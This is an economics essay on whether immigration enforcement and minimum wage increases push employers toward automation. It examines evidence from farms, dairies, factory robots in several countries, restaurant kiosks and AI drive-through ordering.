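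The shock to farms was smaller at first than headlines suggested. Undocumented immigrants make up around 40 percent of hired crop workers, according to Alejandro Gutiérrez-Li's 2026 farm labor outlook, carried by the Oklahoma Farm Report. Yet Martin and Rutledge (2026) found in *Trump, Migration, and Agriculture* that farm employment was about as high in the first eight months of 2025 as a year earlier. Their finding relies on the same household survey. They explain that closing the border mattered little because most undocumented farm workers came in the 1990s and early 2000s, and few recent arrivals take farm jobs. Some workers stayed home after a nearby raid, but they usually returned when the agents left. An absence of a few weeks can ruin a harvest, but it gives farmers little reason to buy a machine that takes years to pay for itself.

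### Earlier crackdowns by county police

An older program, 287(g), provides evidence over a longer period. It lets local police act as immigration agents, and by 2010 it covered 51 counties. Counties with many immigrants may have been more likely to join, which would distort a simple comparison between counties that joined and those that didn't. *Is ICE freezing US agriculture?* (Ifft and Jodlowski, 2022) therefore uses the occupancy of county jails before the program as an instrument for joining it.

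Farms in participating counties spent more on labor even though farm employment fell, so each worker seems to have cost more. They also spent more on fuel even as the amount of farmed land fell. Ifft and Jodlowski interpret the higher fuel spending as a sign of greater machine use, but conclude that machines and US-born workers only partly replaced the missing immigrants. Fuel spending doesn't show whether farmers bought new machines or ran old ones for longer.

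Workers could escape these crackdowns by moving. An earlier version of the study (Ifft and Jodlowski, 2016) reported that farms in neighboring counties appeared to gain workers. Part of the shortage in one county therefore came from workers moving to the next, which would happen less in a national crackdown.

Dairy farms responded similarly. Charlton and Kostandini (2021) found in *Can Technology Compensate for a Labor Shortage?* that dairies in 287(g) counties became more likely to use certain labor-saving technologies and produced more per unit of labor. But the number of dairies and total milk production in those counties fell. The substitution and scale effects predict both results.

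### What California farmers did

The best evidence on farmers' responses since 2025 is Rutledge and Win's *Findings from the California Farmer Immigration Enforcement Survey* (2026). They surveyed farmers in late 2025 and early 2026 with the California Farm Bureau, a growers' organization, and 512 replied. Less than 1 percent had lost workers directly to enforcement, but about 15 percent had lost workers who were afraid of it, according to Agri-Pulse's *Survey finds raids impacted farm production*. These farms lost about 17 percent of their workforce on average. If they were of typical size, that is about 2.5 percent of the workforce on all the farms surveyed.

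About 14 percent of the farmers surveyed cut production by planting less or leaving crops to spoil. Others used labor contractors or hired foreign workers on H-2A visas for temporary and seasonal farm jobs. Neither Agri-Pulse nor *Survey finds raids impacted California farm production* (Hampton) lists machine purchases among the responses. The survey came too early to capture investments that take time, and it relies on farmers' own accounts of their reasons.

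Mark Lopez, who grows strawberries in Orange County, could not immediately replace absent workers with a machine. He told Hampton that about 60 percent of his 160 workers stayed away for two to three months, although no raid took place on his land. Much of his strawberry crop rotted, and he then had to pay people to remove the spoiled fruit.

### Machines on sale and machines on trial

Milking robots are the clearest case of a machine that farmers can buy now. A robot identifies each cow by its collar, cleans the udder and attaches the milking cups without a worker. A unit that can milk 60 to 70 cows costs about $250,000, according to *Labor Constraints and Automation Trends in California and Wisconsin Dairy Farming* (Peña-Lévano, Burney and colleagues, 2025). Robots for a herd of 250 cows would cost about $1 million, and the farm would also need a new or altered barn.

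In early 2024, before the crackdown, Peña-Lévano and colleagues surveyed 556 dairy farmers in the two states. They found that 4.7 percent had milking robots, 14.8 percent were considering them, and about 80 percent said they would not adopt them. Farmers considering robots reported more trouble finding and keeping workers than those who were not interested. This fits the theory, but the survey links farmers' opinions to their plans and does not show that a labor shortage caused them to buy robots.

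If a robot lasts ten years, its purchase price comes to $25,000 a year, and maintenance adds at least $7,500. At $18 an hour, roughly what Martin and Rutledge give as average farm earnings, the robot must save about 35 hours of work a week to pay for itself. This rough calculation ignores interest, barn work and any extra milk. If labor cost rose by 10 percent, the robot would need to save about 32 hours a week, which would matter only to dairies already close to buying one.

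Michigan State University's *Dairy farm labor shortages, adaptation strategies and preferences for workforce policy options* reports that dairies short of workers are 30 percent more likely to consider reducing milk production and 21 percent more likely to consider raising wages, but only 6 percent more likely to consider labor-saving technology.

Appelbaum describes a dairy in upstate New York that automated because of immigration enforcement. Its owner, Dale Hemminger, bought his first milking robots in 2007, after the authorities arrested one of his workers, and he now employs half as many people as he would otherwise need. The case supports the idea that fear of losing workers can lead a farmer to automate, but it is only one farm, and a purchase in 2007 doesn't show that robot sales have risen since 2025.

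Robots that pick delicate fruit are at an earlier stage. Diane Charlton of Montana State University reported in 2026 that a prototype picked 70 to 75 percent of the apples in recent orchard trials, taking at best 3.6 seconds per apple. The economist Philip Martin, quoted in The Packer's *Economists on the Labor Trends That Will Define the Future*, assumes that people pick 95 percent and says it is hard to get workers to pick what a machine has missed. He expects mechanical picking in "maybe five or maybe in 15 years".

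Developers are also working on strawberry harvesters, but Martin and Rutledge write that current fruit-picking machines are too slow and miss too much fruit to compete with people. Robots that harvest strawberries or lettuce appear to have no published prices or sales figures. The head of the Monterey County Farm Bureau told Hampton that enforcement had not targeted the Salinas Valley, where a large share of the country's fresh vegetables grow, so vegetable growers may also have felt less pressure to look for harvesting robots.

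Evidence that farms are buying AI machines is harder to find than claims about what the machines can do. According to Appelbaum, a laser weeder that uses AI to recognize weeds can clear as much land in a day as about 75 workers, but he gives no price or sales figures. He also mentions Amazon's forecast that automation will make more than half a million of its jobs unnecessary by 2033, which is not a response to the arrests.

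California raised the minimum monthly wage of sheep and goat herders from $2,200 in 2019 to $4,820 in 2025. Like lettuce growers after 1964, ranchers had no suitable machine to buy. Martin and Rutledge report that they gave each herder more animals, switched to hourly pay or went out of business. Almost all the herders are still foreign workers on H-2A visas.

### The cut in guest workers' pay

Growers can hire H-2A workers only if the Labor Department certifies that too few US workers are available and that the hiring will not hurt US workers' pay. To protect that pay, the department sets a minimum wage for H-2A jobs in each state. For most of the program's history, this minimum was the average wage of farmworkers in the state or region.

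On October 2, 2025, the Labor Department lowered the minimum wage for H-2A jobs. For an estimated 92 percent of these jobs, the minimum is now based on about the 17th percentile of pay in the occupation, meaning that about 17 percent of workers earn less, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order on Parties’ Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The department then subtracts an amount for the free housing that employers must provide. Minimum wages fell by $1.12 to $3.18 an hour, depending on the state, according to Farm Policy News' *Immigration Crackdown Hurting Ag, Labor Dept. Concedes* (2025).

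The minimum wage for H-2A farmworkers in California fell from $19.97 to $16.90 an hour (Wallace, 2026, *Trump's farmworker pay cut moved $2.5 billion a year*). The new federal rate was $16.45, but the state's higher minimum wage overrides it (California Farm Bureau, 2026, *Federal Judge Denies Preliminary Injunction on H-2A Rule*).

The Labor Department justified the cut partly by arguing that immigration enforcement had caused acute labor shortages on farms. It had a motive to describe an emergency, because it wanted to skip the usual public comment period, but it was also admitting a drawback of the administration's own policy. It expected the cut to move about $2.46 billion a year from workers to employers. It also expected growers to hire about 119,000 more H-2A workers, on top of the record 398,258 jobs it certified in fiscal year 2025.

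Lower pay for guest workers reduces the savings from a harvesting machine. Gutiérrez-Li expects the pay cut to discourage investment in automation and leave growers exposed if a later government raises the minimum again. The trade association Western Growers wrote in its magazine Western Grower & Shipper (2026) that the reform "changed the math" in favor of visa workers.

The lower wages may not last. In August 2026 the court ruled the new method unlawful but left the rates in place while the department writes a replacement. Wallace reports that the department has until December 30, 2026, and that the old rates return if it misses the deadline. The U.S. Department of Labor warned in *OFLC Announces Updates to Implementation of the H-2A Adverse Effect Wage Rate* (2026) that employers may also owe back pay for work since September 2, although it opposes this.

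### Both policies on one farm

A hypothetical California farm employs 100 local pickers at $19.97 an hour, the old H-2A minimum and so roughly the average farm wage. Enforcement frightens away 17 of them, in line with the average loss among affected farms in the California survey, and the farm replaces them with H-2A workers. Martin and Rutledge estimate that an H-2A worker costs about $30 an hour, including housing and other expenses. If that estimate holds for California at the old wage, the $3.07 pay cut lowers the cost to $26.93. A hypothetical future machine could do an hour's picking for $28, including the cost of missed and damaged fruit.

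| Situation | Hourly cost of the 17 jobs, per worker | Average hourly cost across all 100 jobs | Machine at $28 for the 17 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crackdown | $19.97 | $19.97 | Does not pay |
| H-2A replacements at the old wage | $30.00 | $21.68 | Pays |
| H-2A replacements at the new wage | $26.93 | $21.15 | Does not pay |

Enforcement raises the cost of the 17 jobs by about $10 an hour, and the pay cut offsets about $3 of that. The farm still has more reason to automate than before the crackdown, but not enough to buy this machine. For the other 83 jobs, the machine is too expensive in all three cases.

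The example probably overstates the incentive to automate. It leaves out payroll taxes on the local workers, and Martin and Rutledge note that H-2A workers are typically younger and pick more per hour. The lower minimum wage may also hold down local pay, which was the court's main concern. If the 83 remaining workers earned $1.43 an hour less, the farm's average labor cost would return to its original level.

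A grower who already relied entirely on H-2A workers has little to fear from the arrests and, in this example, gets a 10 percent cut in labor cost, which makes machines less attractive than before 2025. The crackdown makes machines more attractive to dairies, which need milkers all year and so generally cannot use the seasonal H-2A program. Dairies can also already buy a working robot. If the crackdown is speeding up automation anywhere in farming, the first sign should be a rise in milking-robot sales to dairies that depend on immigrant workers.

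## Minimum wages and factory robots

Employers facing a higher minimum wage can still find staff, so they have less need for machines than growers did when the braceros left. If a higher minimum wage leads firms to automate anywhere, it should do so in factories, where robots have welded, painted and packed for decades. Industrial robots also have their own customs code, so researchers can observe firms buying them instead of inferring machine use from fuel bills.

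### American factories on both sides of a state border

Brynjolfsson, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Minimum Wages and Rise of the Robots*, linked confidential Census Bureau data on manufacturers to customs records of robot imports from 1992 to 2021. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Top AI economist who found ‘significant and disproportionate impact’ on entry-level jobs*, describes the sample as about 240,000 single-plant firms. (The title of Lichtenberg's article refers to Brynjolfsson's separate work on AI and young workers.) A single-plant firm faces only one state's minimum wage, so it is clear which state's law applied when it bought a robot. The study counts a firm as an adopter from its first robot import, with suppliers in Japan, Germany and Switzerland.

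Robot use grew faster in states where minimum wages grew faster, but this is weak evidence that higher minimum wages caused the growth. econlife (2026) lists Michigan, Indiana and Kansas among the states with the most adoption, along with California and Washington. Indiana and Kansas never set a minimum above the federal one over the same period, and Michigan and Indiana make cars, which carmakers build with many robots whatever the minimum wage.

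Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore prefer comparing firms in counties on either side of a state border. Lichtenberg reports that in this comparison a 10 percent higher minimum wage was associated with 8.4 percent more robot adoption, close to the state-level result. The estimate held up when the researchers controlled for firms' size, age and industry and for state right-to-work laws, which weaken unions. *Minimum Wages and the Rise of the Robots* (2026), the version the Census Bureau published in July, again puts the effect at roughly 8 percent "relative to the mean".

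That phrase means 8 percent of the average adoption rate, not 8 percent of all firms. As an illustration, suppose that 1.00 percent of firms adopt robots. A 10 percent higher minimum wage then raises the share to 1.08 percent, which is an increase of 0.08 percentage points. The number of extra robot users depends entirely on the starting rate:

| Share of firms adopting robots (hypothetical) | Share with a 10 percent higher minimum wage | Extra adopters per 10,000 firms |
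|---|---|---|
| 0.20% | 0.216% | 1.6 |
| 1.00% | 1.08% | 8 |
| 5.00% | 5.40% | 40 |

Only 1.3 percent of US firms used robotics in 2018, according to a survey of more than 850,000 firms cited by Deng, Plümpe and Stegmaier (2023) in *Robot Adoption at German Plants*. The survey covers all industries outside farming and counts all users, not just new ones, so it is only a rough guide to the adoption rate in factories. At a rate of 1.3 percent, a 10 percent higher minimum wage would add about one robot-using firm in a thousand. A 50 percent increase would add about five, if the response stayed proportional.

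### Possible errors in the American estimate

Import records miss a factory's adoption of robots if it bought them from an American dealer that did the importing. If the records miss the same share of adopters everywhere, this has little effect on the estimated percentage change in adoption. For example, if they miss half of all adopters, a true rise from 1.00 to 1.08 percent would appear as a rise from 0.50 to 0.54 percent. That is still an 8 percent increase, although the effect in percentage points would be only half its true size. The estimated percentage change would be wrong only if firms changed how they bought robots when the minimum wage changed.

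A more serious difficulty is that few American factory workers earn the minimum wage. Suppose one worker in ten does, and a 10 percent increase raises only those workers' pay. The factory's wage bill then grows by less than 1 percent. If adoption rises by 8 percent, its elasticity with respect to wages is more than 8, which is hard to believe. The true elasticity would be smaller if employers also raised pay for people just above the minimum, to keep a gap between new and experienced staff. Another possibility is that states tend to raise their minimum wages when local factories are buying robots for other reasons.

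Chen (2019), in *What Do Establishments Do When Wages Increase*, partly avoids this difficulty by measuring the response to the wages that factories actually paid, using state minimum wages as the instrument. Over 23 years, a 1 percent rise in production workers' hourly wage led US factories to cut those workers' hours by 0.7 percent and spend 2.7 percent more on machinery and equipment. This supports the direction of the robot result, and the elasticity is more believable. The 2.7 percent figure is for yearly spending, which can change much faster than the number of machines in use. If a factory normally replaces a tenth of its equipment each year, 2.7 percent more spending adds only about 0.3 percent to its stock of machines in the first year.

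Border comparisons can also be biased. Dube, Lester and Reich (2010) compared restaurants in neighboring counties across state borders and found no relationship between minimum wages and employment. Jha, Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez (2026), in *What's Across the Border*, overturned that result by comparing places within commuting zones that cross state lines, which they consider a better definition of a local economy. They attribute the difference to a positive bias in the county comparisons. If the bias arises because counties with rising minimum wages were growing faster anyway, factories there may also have bought more robots for that reason, and the 8.4 percent estimate would be too high.

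Owners may also build new labor-intensive plants on the low-wage side of a border. The high-wage side would then have a larger share of automated plants even if no firm had replaced a worker with a robot. Controls for industry only partly correct for this, because plants in the same industry can use very different amounts of labor.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not measure what happened to workers after a firm bought robots. Robert Seamans, a coauthor, says in NYU Stern's *Minimum Wage Hikes Accelerate the Robot Revolution* that the research "does not imply that minimum wages are inherently harmful" and recommends retraining for workers whose employers modernize.

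### China before and after 2008

Minimum wages differ across Chinese cities. *Labor Costs and the Adoption of Robots in China* (Fan, Hu and Tang, 2021) used these differences to compare firms in neighboring cities on opposite sides of provincial borders. It identified adopters from customs data, as the American researchers did. It found almost no effect of minimum wages on robot adoption from 2004 to 2007. From 2008 to 2012, a 10 percent higher minimum wage raised the probability that a firm would adopt robots by 0.11 percentage points.

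The average probability of adoption in the later period was 0.19 percent, so the effect is 58 percent relative to the mean, about seven times the American figure. In percentage points, however, the two effects are similar, so a similar increase in adoption can be reported as large or small. China's 0.11 points are 11 extra adopters per 10,000 firms. In the United States, an 8 percent effect means 8 to 10 extra adopters per 10,000 firms if the starting rate is between 1.0 and 1.3 percent.

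Two things could explain why the effect appeared only after 2007. Robots may have become cheap or capable enough to compete with Chinese workers. If so, a wage rise in 2005 would have changed few decisions because robots were still far too expensive for nearly every task. Rising wages could also explain the timing, even if robots had not changed, because they brought more tasks close to the adoption threshold. Fan and colleagues found a stronger effect in the coastal region, where wages are higher. That fits the wage explanation, although coastal factories are also closer to ports and robot suppliers.

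Stricter enforcement is the remaining possible explanation. A minimum wage raises labor costs only if employers comply with it, and China's Labor Contract Law, which took effect in January 2008, strengthened workers' legal claims. Differences between firms provide mixed evidence for this explanation. The effect was stronger among private firms, which may have been more likely than state-owned ones to underpay before 2008. But it was also stronger among highly productive firms, which had less reason to break the law.

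Part of the change may reflect how rare robots were in the earlier period. If only 0.02 percent of firms had been adopting them then, the same 58 percent response would have been about 0.01 percentage points, too small for most studies to detect. In that case, the proportional response may have been there all along. Cheaper robots and higher wages seem the most likely causes of the change, since both would also have raised the number of adopters, but the published comparison does not separate their effects from those of enforcement.

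*Minimum Wages and the Rise of Firms' Robot Adoption in China*, by Freeman, Liu and colleagues, used data on robot imports from 2001 to 2012 and also found that minimum wages raised adoption. China imported most of its robots in those years, so customs data miss fewer of them than they would in a country with a large robot industry. The effect was larger for big firms and in industries with a lot of routine work.

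Freeman and colleagues also found that firms that bought robots increased their output, productivity and average wages, and employed more people. Yet they estimate that one robot replaces about 15 workers. The two results are compatible if robots let a firm sell more. Suppose a firm with 300 workers buys four robots and can then make its old output with 240 people. If its lower costs let it increase output by 25 percent, and it buys a fifth robot to match, it needs 300 people again.

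Growth at these firms does not show that total employment rose, because they may have taken sales from competitors without robots. Koch, Manuylov and Smolka (2021), whose Spanish results Deng and colleagues summarize, found that firms that were already larger or exporting were more likely to buy robots, so some of the Chinese adopters would probably have grown without them.

### Turkey's 33.5 percent increase in 2016

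Turkey raised its minimum wage by 33.5 percent in 2016, a much larger and more sudden change than American states usually make. In *The Impact of Minimum Wage Shock on Robot Adaption in Turkey*, Akgunduz, Aytun and Cilasun (2024) applied a difference-in-differences design to government records for manufacturers from 2009 to 2019. Since every firm faced the same new minimum, they compared firms by the share of employees who had earned roughly the minimum in 2015. Firms with a larger share faced a larger cost increase.

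Across all firms, they found no significant effect on the probability of importing a robot. Most firms in the sample were small, and small manufacturers in Turkey almost never buy robots. Of all 465,587 manufacturers, 716 (about 0.15 percent) had ever imported one, compared with 258 (13 percent) of the 2,006 firms with at least 250 employees. Among medium and large firms, those with more minimum-wage workers did become more likely to import robots. Fixed costs explain this difference well, as they do for tomato farms.

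Akgunduz and colleagues write that a "one-point increase" in the share of minimum-wage workers raised the probability of importing a robot by 2.7 percent at large firms. The share evidently runs from 0 to 1, so a one-point increase is the difference between a firm where nobody earns the minimum and one where everyone does. If it meant one percentage point, a large firm with 40 percent of its staff at the minimum would have become 108 percentage points more likely to import a robot, which is impossible. A large firm with 20 percent of its staff at the minimum became only about half a percentage point more likely to import a robot than a large firm with none.

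At Turkish firms that import robots, only 4.8 percent of workers earn the minimum wage, compared with more than 40 percent of all employees. Even a 33.5 percent rise in the minimum wage therefore added at most about 1.6 percent to these firms' combined wage bill, unless they also raised pay for workers who earned more than the minimum. This limits how much automation any minimum wage can cause in manufacturing, because firms that can buy robots mostly pay more than the minimum already, and the firms it affects most are usually too small to buy them.

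In the Turkish study, the response was stronger in industries with more competition between firms. A factory that cannot raise its prices may buy a robot to cut costs, even as it produces less and scraps other equipment. The study is about which firms import robots, so this result can be consistent with the standard formula, in which a wage rise is more likely to reduce an industry's total use of machines when customers can easily buy elsewhere.

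### Germany's first national minimum wage

Germany introduced its first national minimum wage, of €8.50 an hour, in January 2015. Deng and colleagues measured robot use by adding questions to a large national survey of employers in 2019. Unlike import data, the survey also counts robots that plants bought within Germany, which makes many robots itself. Of the 15,307 plants in the sample, 184 began using robots between 2015 and 2018. In estimates weighted to represent the whole country, 1.55 percent of all plants and 8.22 percent of manufacturing plants had robots by 2018.

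The researchers compared plants that reported in 2015 that they had raised wages because of the new law with plants that had not. Manufacturers that had raised wages were about 3 percentage points more likely to adopt robots over the next four years, after adjustment for plant size, industry, exports and other characteristics. The margin of error runs from roughly zero to 6 points. With fewer adjustments, the estimate falls to 1.6 points and is no longer statistically significant. Splitting the four years into two periods gives a somewhat more precise estimate of 1.5 points per period. The researchers found no effect outside manufacturing.

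Deng and colleagues call this evidence suggestive and their whole analysis correlational. Plants that had paid less than €8.50 differed from other plants in many ways, and some may have been planning to automate already. The German and Turkish studies don't independently confirm the 8 percent figure, although Lichtenberg presents them as part of the same pattern as the American study. The German link is too uncertain, and the Turkish effect depends too much on firm size.

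The German survey also suggests how much the American study leaves out by counting only a firm's first robots. The number of robots in German manufacturing grew by 44 percent between 2014 and 2018. New adopters accounted for only 13 percentage points of that growth, and plants that already had robots accounted for the rest. The top 5 percent of users owned about half of all robots in Germany. A policy could therefore have a large effect on the number of robots and a small one on the number of users, or the reverse.

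Outside manufacturing, German plants that reported trouble finding skilled workers were 0.8 percentage points less likely to adopt robots. Deng and colleagues suggest that skilled workers complement robots, so plants that cannot find such workers have less use for robots. A shortage of technicians and a higher minimum wage for packers both raise labor costs, but the shortage may reduce robot purchases while the higher wage may increase them.

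*The German minimum wage* draws on the same employer survey and finds that the law raised affected establishments' labor costs but had no apparent effect on their capital investment or productivity. This is compatible with the robot result because robots are so rare that a few dozen extra adopters would hardly change average investment in a survey of thousands of plants.

### Studies that find lower investment

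Some American research finds that companies invest less after a minimum wage increase. Gustafson and Kotter (2022), in *Higher Minimum Wages Reduce Capital Expenditures*, compared publicly traded companies in states where a federal increase applied with similar companies in states where it had no direct effect because the state minimum was already higher. In retail, restaurants and entertainment, companies subject to the increase cut their capital spending, mostly one to two years after the law took effect. Gustafson and Kotter found little change in other industries. Before the increase, investment had followed similar trends in both groups of states.

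An earlier draft, Gustafson and Kotter's *Minimum Wage and Corporate Policies* (2018), describes this as scaling down. Companies opened fewer establishments on balance and spent less on buying other businesses, but their research and development did not change. As an example, Gustafson said in Pennsylvania Business Report's *Penn State Report* that if ten people are thinking of opening a second store, one or two will cancel or delay it because of the minimum wage increase.

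The results conflict less than they seem to. Capital spending includes buildings, shelves and ovens as well as machines that replace workers. A chain that cancels a new restaurant saves the cost of the whole building, which is far more than it might spend on ordering kiosks in its existing restaurants. Shops and restaurants also have fewer tasks that existing machines can do, so the scale effect outweighs the substitution effect there. In factories, where robots are a realistic alternative, Chen found higher spending on machinery. A forecast that applied the factory result to restaurants, or the reverse, could get the direction of the effect wrong.

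The response has also changed over time. Bharath, Cho and Hertzel studied American companies from 1984 to 2017 in *The Dynamics of Labor Market Frictions, Input Substitution, and Corporate Investment*. Before 2000, a minimum wage one standard deviation higher went with investment 24.6 percent lower relative to the mean. After 2000, the effect was practically zero.

The change was greatest in industries with a lot of routine work, which suggests that automation had become a better alternative to cutting back. It was also large among companies that already operated in China before a 1999 trade agreement made it easier to move production there. Some companies may therefore have kept investing because they could replace American workers with foreign workers rather than machines. Weaker unions and competition from Chinese imports also appear to have contributed, so not all of the shift counts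 as evidence of automation.

Still, the timing resembles the Chinese result, where minimum wages began to affect robot adoption only once robots were practical. The American robot estimate averages over 1992 to 2021, including years when few firms would have considered using robots. econlife reports that Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry that their average may be too low because adoption sped up in the later years. Faster adoption does not prove that firms had become more sensitive to wages. But even if the response stays at 8 percent, each increase in the minimum wage adds more robot users as robots become more common.

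## Minimum wages, ordering kiosks and office software

Higher minimum wages affect restaurants and shops more than factories. In 2018, hotels and restaurants employed about 31 percent of American workers earning close to the minimum wage, and shops employed another 19 percent (Dai and Qiu, 2024, *Minimum Wage Hikes and Technology Adoption*). Many people predict that a higher minimum wage will lead fast-food restaurants to install kiosks, touch screens on which customers order without a cashier. Wendy's began installing them in 2017, after its labor costs rose in 2016. But chains also installed kiosks where the minimum wage had not changed, so a fair test has to check whether kiosks arrived sooner where it had risen.

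### Touch screens at McDonald's

Ashenfelter and Jurajda (2021) ran this test on McDonald's in *Wages, Minimum Wages, and Price Pass-Through*. Every year from 2016 to 2020, interviewers called most of the chain's US restaurants and asked for the price of a Big Mac and the hourly wage of an ordinary crew member. From 2017 they also asked about touch-screen ordering. McDonald's suits the test because its restaurants use nearly identical methods, and in 2016 almost half of them paid crew exactly the local minimum wage.

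The share of restaurants with touch screens rose from 20 percent in 2017 to 73 percent in 2020, while many states and cities were raising their minimum wages. Ashenfelter and Jurajda compared the year in which each restaurant introduced touch screens with changes in its local minimum wage. A 10 percent higher minimum wage was associated with a 1.7 percentage point lower chance of introducing touch screens in a given year. This is the opposite of what we would expect if higher minimum wages sped up automation, although the estimate's margin of error almost includes zero.

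Because investment can respond slowly, they also compared 2010, when they assume no restaurant had touch screens, with 2020. Over the decade, the minimum wage made practically no difference to the share of restaurants with touch screens. The margin of error rules out an increase of more than about 0.6 percentage points for a 10 percent higher minimum. Since 73 percent of restaurants had touch screens, that is a relative increase of less than 1 percent, compared with about 8 percent for robots in American factories.

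The restaurants raised their prices instead. A 10 percent higher minimum wage raised crew wages by about 7 percent and the price of a Big Mac by about 1.4 percent. That price increase covers the whole cost increase if labor makes up 20 percent of costs, and about 70 percent of it if labor makes up 30 percent. Ashenfelter and Jurajda found no effect on the number of restaurants that opened or closed.

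One possible reason for the lack of an effect on kiosks is that they were already worth buying at any American wage. They may also pay for themselves partly by increasing revenue, which is one reason chains want them, according to the trade publication Food On Demand.

### California's $20 fast-food wage

On April 1, 2024, California raised the minimum wage for fast-food workers from $16 to $20 an hour. The law covers chains with at least 60 locations nationwide (Capital & Main, *Economist Michael Reich on Why California Fast-Food Wages Can Rise*). Pay rose by much less than the 25 percent increase in the minimum, because some cities already had higher minimum wages and some chains already paid more. In-N-Out, for instance, offered new staff $17.50 in 2023.

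Economists disagree about the law's effects on jobs and prices. Michael Reich of the University of California, Berkeley, used private data on payrolls, job postings, phone locations and delivery menus, according to *Economists warned California not to raise the minimum wage to $20* (Rogelberg, 2026). *Labor Market Effects of California's $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage* (Dube, 2026) and *Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage* (Jeffrey Clemens, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) used official employment data to study the effects on jobs. The price estimate in the last row of the table comes from *The Effects of California's $20 Fast Food Minimum Wage on Prices* (Clemens, Edwards and colleagues, 2026).

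| Study | Fast-food pay | Fast-food jobs | Prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reich | Up 11% | No loss | Up 1.5% |
| Dube | Up about 7% | Down 0.3% to 1.3% | – |
| Clemens and colleagues | – | Down 1.5% to 3% after one year, about 3.5% after two | Up 3.3% to 3.6% |

Dube reports the change in jobs for each 1 percent rise in actual pay, and the table shows his two main estimates multiplied by the 7 percent pay rise. The estimate with the smaller loss gives more weight to states where fast-food employment had followed the same trend as California's before the law. Across all 32 versions of his analysis, the results range from a loss of about 2 percent to a gain of about 2 percent.

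Other policies complicate the comparison. After California passed its law, 28 other states raised their minimum wages, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. If those increases also reduced employment, comparing California with the rest of the country understates its job losses. The two-year estimate could also overstate the law's effect, because it may include jobs lost to immigration raids. Rogelberg cites a study from the University of California, Merced, in which private employment in California fell by 3.1 percent after the raids increased.

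Some of the larger claims about job losses are unreliable. The 10,700 lost jobs attributed to the law in one industry-funded report were counted from almost ten months before it took effect, according to the local news site Stocktonia (2026). The Hoover Institution, a conservative think tank, retracted a similar report because its author had misinterpreted some of the data.

The two price estimates measure different things. Reich used fast-food menu prices. He reasons that labor makes up 30 percent of a restaurant's costs, so an 11 percent pay rise adds about 3 percent to total costs, and customers pay about half of that. Clemens and colleagues used official price indices for all food eaten away from home, including meals in full-service restaurants, which the law does not cover. They think full-service restaurants raised their prices too.

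Higher pay also reduced staff turnover. Dube's estimates imply a drop of roughly 12 to 29 percent. Losing a worker costs a fast-food restaurant $5,864 on average, according to a figure cited by Rogelberg, so the savings from lower turnover offset part of the wage increase.

### Kiosks in California and AI at the drive-through

None of these job estimates can show whether machines replaced workers, and no published study appears to have counted kiosks in California and in other states before and after April 2024.

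The evidence for a surge in California comes mainly from people with a stake in the question. Sam Zietz, who heads the kiosk company GRUBBRR, told Food On Demand that demand was "off the charts". Stephen Owen, an economics lecturer at the University of California, Santa Cruz, visited more than 100 fast-food outlets with a team of students. Their report links the higher wage to more kiosks, mobile apps and AI ordering, according to a commentary in CalMatters (2026). The report relied mainly on interviews with managers and owners, and Reich objects that Owen's team did not check these accounts with workers. It also covered only Californian outlets, so it can't separate the effect of the wage from a national trend. CNN (2024) reported in the month of the increase that restaurants were automating even in states where the minimum wage had not gone up.

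AI order-taking, in which a program talks to drivers at the drive-through, has also spread well beyond states with rising minimum wages. By July 2026, Taco Bell had it in more than 890 restaurants across 38 states, according to *Taco Bell ramps up voice AI use across nearly 900 drive-thrus* (Revell, 2026). Even if those 38 states included California and all 28 states on the Cato Institute's list, at least nine of them had not raised their minimum wage in that period. Dai and Qiu mention a Checkers franchisee near Atlanta who installed voice ordering to cope with a labor shortage during the pandemic. She planned no job cuts and was trying to hire. Georgia follows the federal minimum wage, which had not changed since 2009.

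McDonald's withdrew its first AI ordering system in 2024, the same year California raised the wage. It removed the technology from more than 100 restaurants after working with IBM for nearly three years, according to PYMNTS, a business news site. ABC News' *McDonald's testing new AI ordering technology at some drive-thrus* (2026) reports that videos of wrong orders had spread on social media. A higher wage gives a restaurant little reason to keep a system whose mistakes take up staff time and annoy customers.

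In June 2026 McDonald's began testing a replacement, built with Google, at five American restaurants. A franchisee reported that the system completed about 90 percent of orders without an employee's help. McDonald's plans to start a national rollout in 2027, according to PYMNTS's *McDonald's Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru* (2026). The same franchisee account said every US restaurant was receiving the necessary hardware, The Washington Times (2026) reported. The company's finance chief said the system could save a typical restaurant at least 50 hours of work a week but that the aim was not to reduce staff, according to Durbin's *McDonald's bets $8.5 billion on a sweeping restaurant makeover* (2026). Employees could spend the time on hospitality or breading chicken by hand.

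The technology is also improving quickly, independently of wage policy. At Checkers and Rally's, AI takes 1.1 million drive-through orders a month, and the number that needed a crew member fell by half between January and December 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally's AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026). When crew members step in less often, automating an order costs less at every wage level.

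Chick-fil-A has decided against AI order-taking. Its chief executive said people would continue to take orders because personal contact is central to the chain's hospitality (Betz, 2026, *Chick-fil-A rules out AI drive-thru ordering*). The decision applies to its restaurants in California as well as those in low-wage states.

### Technology budgets in restaurants and shops

Dai and Qiu offer the best evidence that higher minimum wages lead restaurants and shops to buy technology. They studied 13 state minimum wage increases between 2014 and 2017, using a commercial survey of information technology (IT) budgets. They compared 5,852 hotels, restaurants and shops in counties on either side of the borders between those states and neighbors that had left their minimum wage unchanged.

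After the increases, the affected businesses raised their yearly IT budgets by 0.51 percent of revenue, from an average of 2.29 percent. This 22 percent rise equals about $35,600 a year for an average business. Other estimates range from $10,328 to $66,808 a year over the first three years. Budgets on the two sides of the border had moved together before the increase and diverged in the year after it. Dai and Qiu found no such change in finance, construction and three other sectors that employ few minimum-wage workers, so a general boom in the affected states is a less likely cause.

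The direction of the effect is easier to believe than its size. An average business in the affected states had about 37 employees, and its minimum wage rose by 86 cents an hour more than its neighbors'. If every employee received the full 86 cents and worked 1,500 hours a year, the wage bill would grow by about $48,000. The actual increase would be smaller, because many employees would already have earned more than the new minimum. Spending another $35,600 a year on technology to limit a cost of that size would rarely make sense, so the lower estimates seem more realistic. The effect also varied a lot between states, with technology budgets rising in nine of the 13 cases and falling in the other four, including Maine, which had the largest minimum wage increase.

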